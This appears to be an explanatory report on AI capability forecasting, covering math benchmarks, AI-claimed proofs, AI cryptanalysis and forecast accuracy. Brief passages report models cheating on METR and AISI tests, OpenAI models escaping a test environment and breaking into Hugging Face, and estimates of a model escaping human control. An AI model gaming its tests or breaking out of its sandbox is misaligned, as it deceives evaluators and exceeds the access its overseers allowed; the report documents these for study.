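| July 2025 | Best system at launch | About 5% | Original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician | 48% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

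QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported the scores from July 2025 and September 2026. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the scores of 5% and 48% in May 2026 would have predicted a score of 95% in early April 2027, seven months later than it happened. In log-odds, the score had risen from −2.94 to −0.08 in ten months, or 0.29 a month. At that rate, the further rise of 3.02 needed to reach 95%, which has log-odds of 2.94, would take about ten and a half months.

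This miss is weak evidence that AI progress in mathematics sped up. The projection is a line through two points, which fits them perfectly whatever the true pattern, and the launch score is based on very few problems. The projected date shifts by more than a month and a half depending on whether the best system solved two or three of the 48 problems. The type of system matters even more. The May score of 48% came from a system that coordinates AI agents, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model alone scored 19%, according to AgentWiki's *frontier math*. Using 19% instead of 48% in the same calculation gives a date in autumn 2028.

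### What the correction did to the forecast

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another seven.

Some errors made models lose points they had earned. In January, Epoch AI had found a Tier 4 problem on which its grading program rejected correct answers, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Other errors were in the problem statements, so a model could solve the problem as written and still not match the expected answer.

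If none of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems could earn a model a point, the highest possible score on the original set was 62%. The launch score of 5% was then 8% of that maximum, and the May score of 48% was 77% of it. An S-curve through 8% and 77% reaches 95% in early October 2026, only about a month after Astra did. If half of the faulty problems could earn a point, the maximum was 81% and the projected date is late January 2027. Errors in the test could therefore explain anywhere from none to most of the seven-month miss.

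Epoch AI repaired or removed the faulty problems, so the old scores understated how well models would do on the new set, and a forecast based on those scores predicted too late a date.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction raised all the models' scores but left their ranking mostly unchanged. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but they could badly mislead someone forecasting a date. A forecaster who updated in June with Claude Fable 5's 88% and kept the old pace of 0.29 a month would have predicted late September, only a few weeks too late. Part of that improvement came from the correction and part from Fable 5 being a newer model.

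### From exam problems to open ones

FrontierMath's problems had known answers. For its next benchmark, Epoch AI turned to *open problems*, which nobody has solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom's website lists 652 that are still unsolved. Many have attracted little attention and may be easy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Bloom therefore chose 68 he considered both difficult and important. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

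A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

Epoch AI tested five models, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems.

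| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The solutions were cheap, but most of the money went to problems Astra never solved, since nobody knew in advance which ones it could solve.

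Astra's lead of two solved problems to zero is probably real. It solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, each time for less than $300, while the other four models failed both. If each model had made only one attempt, the same score could easily have been luck. Claude Fable 5 solved no problems despite having scored 88% on Tier 4, so a high score on exam problems is evidently a poor guide to success on open ones.

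The need to write proofs in Lean may account for some of the failures. In May, an OpenAI model resolved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of that length came from a known theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A model could therefore find a proof but use up its budget before finishing the translation.

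By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is a quarter of the set in about two months. This result can't be compared with Astra's score of 3%, because it includes work by anyone, with any budget and number of attempts. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

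On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed full solutions to roughly 6% of them.

Each published result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computation, the cost per published result was about eleven times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap for a result that specialists might have spent years looking for.

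Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. A year earlier, an OpenAI manager had announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. By October 2026, the doubts were about whether the proofs were correct and whether anyone could understand them.

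### What has been proved, checked or only claimed

Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones, but people still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. The accompanying paper may also contain a different argument from the one Lean checked.

A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has passed an unusually thorough computer check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found it with Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs the next day. They may need months to understand how the proof works. Mathematicians are also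 reviewing a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier, which, if correct, would show that people could solve the problem without AI.

OpenAI has claimed full or partial solutions to several of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the institute that awards the prize has called the problem "apparently" solved but still has to review the proof.

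Another claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is only half of the prize problem. Five outside physicists confirmed in November that the Lean code corresponds to that half, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

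Much of the October release had weaker support. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and by October 10 nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. One of the most prominent claims was a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reported that the proof was still unverified in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had made his work easier, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

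Forecasters predicting how many open problems AI will solve therefore have to define what counts as a solution. OpenAI's total jumped by hundreds in a day if manuscripts count, but a total limited to proofs that specialists have read and accepted will grow only as fast as specialists can review them.

### Does mathematics give early warning?

Solving open mathematical problems takes sustained reasoning, as AI research does, so a model that makes progress on them might be close to being able to do AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, called the Riemann Hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI takes this possibility seriously but suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

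If mathematics gives early warning, its milestones should come before those in the other two fields. In 2025 and 2026, they mostly didn't.

| Period | Mathematics | Cyber attack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| From October 2025 | Tier 4 scores well below 48% | – | Anthropic's models start improving faster |
| April–May 2026 | 48% on Tier 4; a well-known Erdős conjecture resolved | Mythos Preview takes over a simulated company network | – |
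| September 2026 | Tier 4 saturated; Navier–Stokes claim | Release of GPT-6 Astra, which later solves Zero Energy | OpenAI announces its "research intern" |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis | – | METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast |

The acceleration at Anthropic began about seven months before any system reached 48% on Tier 4, and Mythos Preview took over its first simulated network one month before that score. Astra's mathematics score came out three months before its results on Zero Energy. Both results came from the same model, and the delay reflects when AISI could build its simulated network and run the test. Mathematics benchmarks can still give useful early warning in such cases, because evaluators can run them as soon as they have access to a model.

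The correlation between mathematics, hacking and research scores does not show which rises first. A better test would forecast hacking scores from past hacking scores alone, then check whether adding past mathematics scores made the forecast more accurate. Little data exists for such a test, because only a handful of leading models appear each year and developers often improve several skills at once.

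METR's results from November are evidence against a close link between mathematical and research ability. Its researchers found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, even though Claude helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis the same month. The comparison is imperfect because METR tested public models, and some of the strongest mathematics came from unreleased ones. But a gap between the two abilities is plausible, because a mathematician gives the model a precise statement to prove, while much of AI research is open-ended.

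### Ciphers and the software that uses them

AI can threaten encryption by finding mistakes in the software that carries out an encryption method, or by finding a weakness in the mathematics of the method itself. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had already found mistakes in several major encryption libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Developers can fix such a mistake with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every system that uses the method, and replacing the method can take years.

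In July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found mathematical weaknesses too. The most serious was in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Earlier research had shown that certain hidden symmetries in HAWK's mathematics would make an attack easier, but nobody had found one that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours of work, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

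The attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version meant as a test target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. A 96-core server can now break it in under four hours. For HAWK-512, one of the versions intended for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years. Хакер's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the competition because keys twice as large would have made it uncompetitive.

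In Anthropic's other main result, Mythos Preview made an attack on a weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the real cipher's ten. The attacker would also need the encrypted forms of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice. No one could collect that many, so the attack is no threat to AES in practice. Mythos Preview took a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then needed almost a month to check that it was correct.

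*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 encryption methods and related designs, most of them unsuccessful candidates for US standards. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 designs that people already knew how to break. Of the 142 with no known practical attack, they broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. One of these attacks, which recovers the secret key of a design called SpoC, was new as far as Fluri and colleagues know. The hardest targets, weakened versions of ciphers such as AES, remain far from solved. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes the results as early but worth watching.

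The year's most famous proofs matter less for encryption than one might expect from their subjects. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, so a code-breaker could already have used any method that depends on it. In October, OpenAI's model also produced a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain problems must be. Even if the disproof is correct, an algorithm that is faster in theory can still be far too slow to break a cipher. The flaws that models find in software are a more immediate danger, because attackers can use them against systems that people already rely on.

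## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

In the winter of 2024–25, 421 people forecast how well AI systems would do on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For the hacking benchmark Cybench they forecast 62%, and the result was 82%. The leading AI companies also earned about twice as much as the forecasters expected. Other forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it did, so forecasts have erred in both directions.

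### What counts as accurate

Forecasts are *biased* if the errors mostly fall on the same side, for example if the predicted scores are usually too low. Forecasters are well *calibrated* if their confidence matches how often they are right. About 80% of their 80% ranges should contain the result. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow, and anyone who plans around them will be surprised too often. A forecaster whose central estimates are always ten points too low is biased but can still be well calibrated if the ranges are wide enough.

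Checking calibration takes many results, and they should be independent. A single breakthrough can raise scores on five benchmarks at once, and a forecaster who did not expect it will then be wrong five times for the same reason.

The result also depends on who answers. AI researchers may have little practice at giving probabilities, and superforecasters, who have that practice, may not follow the field closely. People who volunteer for a survey about AI progress are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't, and probably expect more progress.

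### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey that produced the forecasts for FrontierMath and Cybench. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran the survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and recruited people mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI reports in its review of the results that 73% of respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

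| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
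| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was 6.6 points too low on average, a modest bias. Calibration on the benchmarks was almost perfect, since 81% of the 684 ranges contained the result. For revenue and public concern, only 65% of 222 ranges did. But all these ranges concern just seven results, so they are weaker evidence about calibration than the same number of ranges for separate results would be.

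The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10 points too high. The combined median was within a point of the result, but it would have been far too low if the survey had closed before the announcement. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from testing Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

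The Cybench forecast was the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts. Respondents expected the best score to rise from 35% to 62% over the year, but it reached 82%. An S-curve from 35% to 82% passes 62% after about six months, so the forecast was roughly half a year late. Epoch AI attributes the error to some respondents not extrapolating the trend and others expecting companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The 35% starting value that AI Digest gave respondents was also out of date, because the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, which would have halved the error.

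By the same calculation, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about five months too early. Respondents expected scores to keep climbing quickly because companies tuned their models for this benchmark. Epoch AI considers this reasoning sound and does not know why scores ended up lower than forecast.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than other respondents did, but their forecasts were not significantly more or less accurate. Accurately forecasting next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

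### Risk levels, revenue and public opinion

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it gave its models. The median respondent put the chance at 60% for hacking and 65% for model autonomy (the ability to act without human direction), and OpenAI raised both. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median was 30%. Epoch AI counts this increase as having happened too, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition of "High". But Binksmith and colleagues had ruled the question ambiguous in May 2025, because OpenAI had replaced the framework the question referred to.

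The assessment of the risk forecasts depends on this one ruling. If the answer is yes, the medians have an average Brier score of 0.26 on the three questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the question doesn't count, the average is 0.14.

The outdated starting value does not explain why the revenue forecast was too low. The starting value of $4.7 billion was again out of date because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the correct value at the end of that year was only about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it from there to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI notes that even a group with unusually high expectations of AI substantially underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow.

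Public concern about AI rose far less than respondents expected. Some thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a leading political issue within the year, but the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem stayed below 1%.

### Experts and superforecasters

Forecasts of mathematics scores were too low long before FrontierMath existed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts in 2021 greatly underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Forecasters in a follow-up contest for 2023 made the same mistake.

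In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the progress that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
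| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. These figures are too low because the results are not independent: better language models raise all four. Even so, the superforecasters clearly underestimated progress, and the experts did somewhat better.

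The tournament also covered energy, weapons and other subjects. On the 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the median of everyone's forecasts did not beat the rule either. The rule benefited from questions about things that change slowly, so it may not do as well on AI. But it takes almost no effort to apply, and a forecaster who departs from it should have a good reason.

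The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

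However, a commenter on that report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous four leaders had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so GPT-5.2 may not have been as far ahead as it appeared. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best score, not true ability. When many models take a short test, at least one will probably score above its true ability by luck, and a forecast of the best score should allow for that.

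AI progress also quickly reached or came close to the panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, more than seven months before the end of the forecast period.

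The experts' longer-term forecast fits poorly with their shorter-term one. They expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which meant doubling about every seven months, close to METR's original trend. But the median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. That is only 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours, so each doubling would take roughly three years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have given the later date without working out what it implied. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was more consistent with their forecast for 2026.

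### AI 2027 against events

The AI 2027 scenario includes enough dates and numbers to be graded. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded in February that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that pace, something the scenario expected after 12 months would take about 18.

The total combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

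The average pace also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. If every prediction had counted equally, the average pace would have been 75%.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come from their dropping older predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, rather than from faster progress. They said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, although they suspected that they had chosen a poor measure of it. They also saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group judged that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the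 scenario.

The scenario's supplement on hacking and security, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicted that the best model inside a leading US company would score 80% on Cybench in December 2025. The best published score was 82%, so this forecast was much more accurate than the survey's median of 62%. Dean had fitted an S-curve to earlier scores, which many of the survey's respondents had not done. His forecast allowed ten attempts per problem and covered unreleased models, so actual capability may have exceeded it by more than two percentage points.

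Dean predicted that in December 2026 a model would succeed at half of the hacking tasks that take a top team of five people five hours. If the work divides evenly, that is 25 hours for one person. In spring 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts. Models seem to have come close to the predicted level more than half a year early, though one simulated network is not a fair sample of hacking tasks.

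The supplement was less accurate about defence. Dean expected the leading US company to be able to protect its model weights from criminal groups and disloyal staff by December 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached the corresponding level of general security, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. Protection of the weights alone might be better.

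Dean also estimated how likely a model would be to succeed if it tried to escape human control. For December 2026, he gave it a 1% chance of gaining enough computing power to run unmonitored work. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. This is not the same as a model copying itself outside its intended servers, which Dean treats as a separate, harder step with a chance below 1%, but it is close to what he considered very unlikely. His scenario also has China stealing a leading model in early 2027, which cannot be judged yet.

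### Forecasts of general AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this forecast testable. The essay interpreted "powerful AI" to mean, among other things, that AI could do virtually all AI research without human help. Under this interpretation, the forecast fails if AI obviously cannot do that or comparable work in other fields by the start of July 2027. The essay gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

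Public evidence indicated that "powerful AI" had not arrived by December 2026. Anthropic's staff credited their faster progress mainly to AI assistance, and the public models that METR tested were still poor at designing research. Anthropic's forecast covers most disciplines, so strong results in mathematics alone do not fulfil it, and only a few months of the forecast period remain.

The case against the forecast has also weakened. Redwood Research argued mainly from METR's trend, which pointed to an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview passed three hours in May. The essay also sketched a timeline in which Anthropic would be right, with research engineers working about five times as fast by September 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain that autumn, but such reports are unreliable, and the timeline also required AI to do virtually all research engineering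 by December.

Even if Anthropic's forecast fails in July, the result would not be decisive, because Anthropic never gave a probability. Redwood Research assumed that it meant about 50%. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The 6% forecast gets 0.88 if powerful AI arrives and less than 0.01 if it doesn't.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related forecast with an earlier deadline, that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. Redwood Research believed this had not come true, though the answer depended on what one counted. The share of code AI writes is also a poor guide to how useful it is. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster at a time when it was probably writing most of the code they kept.

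Forecasts of when general AI will arrive can change a lot without anyone being proved wrong. The AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and colleagues then moved them earlier in 2026. These revisions show that the forecasters responded to evidence, but anyone who had planned around a single date would have had to change the plan twice.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can check calibration on an event that has not happened. It cites an analysis of 95 earlier AI predictions, which could not distinguish experts' forecasts from non-experts' or from past failed predictions. Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs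 about the risks facing humanity by 2100.

### Do forecasters underrate benchmarks and overrate real effects?

Forecasters have underestimated AI performance on most benchmarks in the record, including MATH, MMLU, Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro. The clear exception is SWE-bench Verified, where survey respondents and AI 2027 both predicted higher scores than models achieved. The survey's medians were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

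The claim about real effects does not hold up, because revenue is a real effect and the survey's forecast for it was further off than its forecast for any benchmark. The effects that forecasters overrated were mostly reactions by people and institutions, such as public concern, tighter security at AI companies and a merger of Chinese projects. Customers can start paying for a model within days of its release, whereas a government has to decide to act and then organise its response. This explanation is based on a handful of cases, and anyone who thought of it only after seeing the results should not trust it much.

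AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a test of realistic attacks. It also had to shorten its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking capability.

Selection makes the bias on benchmarks look larger than it is. People write about a benchmark when scores on it jump, and developers train their models for the ones that people write about. When scores barely move, few people go back to check the forecasts. The AI Digest survey and the 2022 tournament avoid part of this problem because their organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. All four of the tournament's AI results exceeded expectations, but only two of the survey's five did so by a wide margin. The survey's respondents expected faster progress than most people and forecast only a year ahead, so its results don't show that forecasters in general have improved.

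The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades all its predictions, which cover much more than benchmarks. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The same people made and graded the predictions. They gave no probabilities, so the 48% hit rate could reflect bold predictions or poor ones.

Timing also distorts the record. A forecast of the best score by the end of the year can be proved too low as soon as one model beats it, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. This is why the misses on LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon were reported within weeks, while any forecasts for 2026 that were too high will not count as misses until after December 31.

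## What does a saturated benchmark say about danger?

Once the best models solve nearly every task in a hacking benchmark, their scores can no longer support a claim that the models are harmless, but they don't prove that the models are dangerous either. A low score is often more informative, as long as the tasks are easier than the attack people are worried about. For example, a model that can't break into a deliberately flawed program is unlikely to break into a company. If it does break into the program, it may still fail at the rest of an intrusion.

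Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model could carry out a serious attack. Their test is fairly easy, so a model with this ability would pass it 95% of the time and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. If the new model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises only to 40%, whereas a failure would lower it to 5%.

A failure is less reassuring when *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, is poor. If the testers gave the model too few tokens or poor tools, a model with the dangerous ability might pass only 60% of the time, the same as a model without it. Either result would then leave the chance that the model has the ability at 30%. Saturation also makes a pass uninformative, because when every new model passes, the result doesn't help identify which of them could carry out an attack.

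### From a score to damage

A high score leads to damage only if several other things are true. The test has to measure the skill it is meant to measure, and that skill has to work on real systems. Someone who wants to do harm has to get access to the model and past its safeguards. The target's defences then have to fail.

AI models can do much worse on real systems than on puzzles. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the Cybench tasks, while the best BountyBench result the paper cites was 12.5%, from an agent running on OpenAI's o3. The comparison is rough because o3 was an older model. Still, someone who saw only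 the Cybench score could easily have overestimated what models could do to real software. Neither BountyBench nor AISI's much harder Zero Energy range had a security team watching for intruders.

Two models with the same benchmark score can pose very different risks, depending on how people access them. A developer can keep safeguards in place on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't enforce them once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

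### When the score itself is wrong

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Only the lowest is within METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

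There is no obviously correct way to count cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill it didn't use, while counting it as failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have solved honestly. The lowest horizon is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, and the highest is weak evidence that it has one. AISI has also found that models cheat in hacking tests, where cheating is especially hard to define because finding an unplanned way around an obstacle may spoil the test but is also part of a hacker's skill.

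Models can also get credit for problems that were in their training data. OpenAI audited the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that frontier models had been trained on some of its problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that reproduces a published solution can pass without being able to solve a similar new problem.

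The audit also found errors that make scores too low. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that repaired every program correctly could still score well below 100%. The audit was much less likely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because those would mostly be on problems that models seemed to solve. Auditors have since found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, so switching to a newer benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

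These errors don't simply cancel out. Memorised solutions make saturation look too alarming, while tests that reject correct work make a low score look too reassuring and can hide how close a benchmark is to saturation, as happened with FrontierMath.

### Learning from how models solve easy tasks

A score records only whether a model succeeded. Two models can both get full marks even if one goes straight to the answer and the other tries a dozen dead ends first. The transcript, a record of everything a model wrote and did, shows how it reached the answer.

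*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and other groups, tested whether this difference predicts results on harder tasks. The researchers simulated saturation with older benchmarks and models, treating a task as saturated if the three best models of the previous six months had all solved it. For each new model, they kept only the transcripts in which it solved a saturated task, so scores could not distinguish one model from another.

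The best method used an AI judge to compare pairs of transcripts. The researchers knew how capable the earlier models were, so they converted the judge's comparisons into an estimate of the new model's capability. They then checked the estimate against the new model's results on harder tasks, which the judge had not seen. Like a capability index, their scale estimated model ability and task difficulty together.

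The table gives the average squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The simple guess was that every new model would be as capable as the average model of the previous half-year.

| Field | Error of the simple guess | Error with the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Hacking | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

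Overall, the judge reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3, which means the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 in the original units. The improvement was statistically significant only for coding and hacking, the fields where it would be most useful for assessing risk. But the simple guess was easy to beat, since it assumed that new models are no better than old ones. A forecaster who extended the recent trend would probably have beaten it too.

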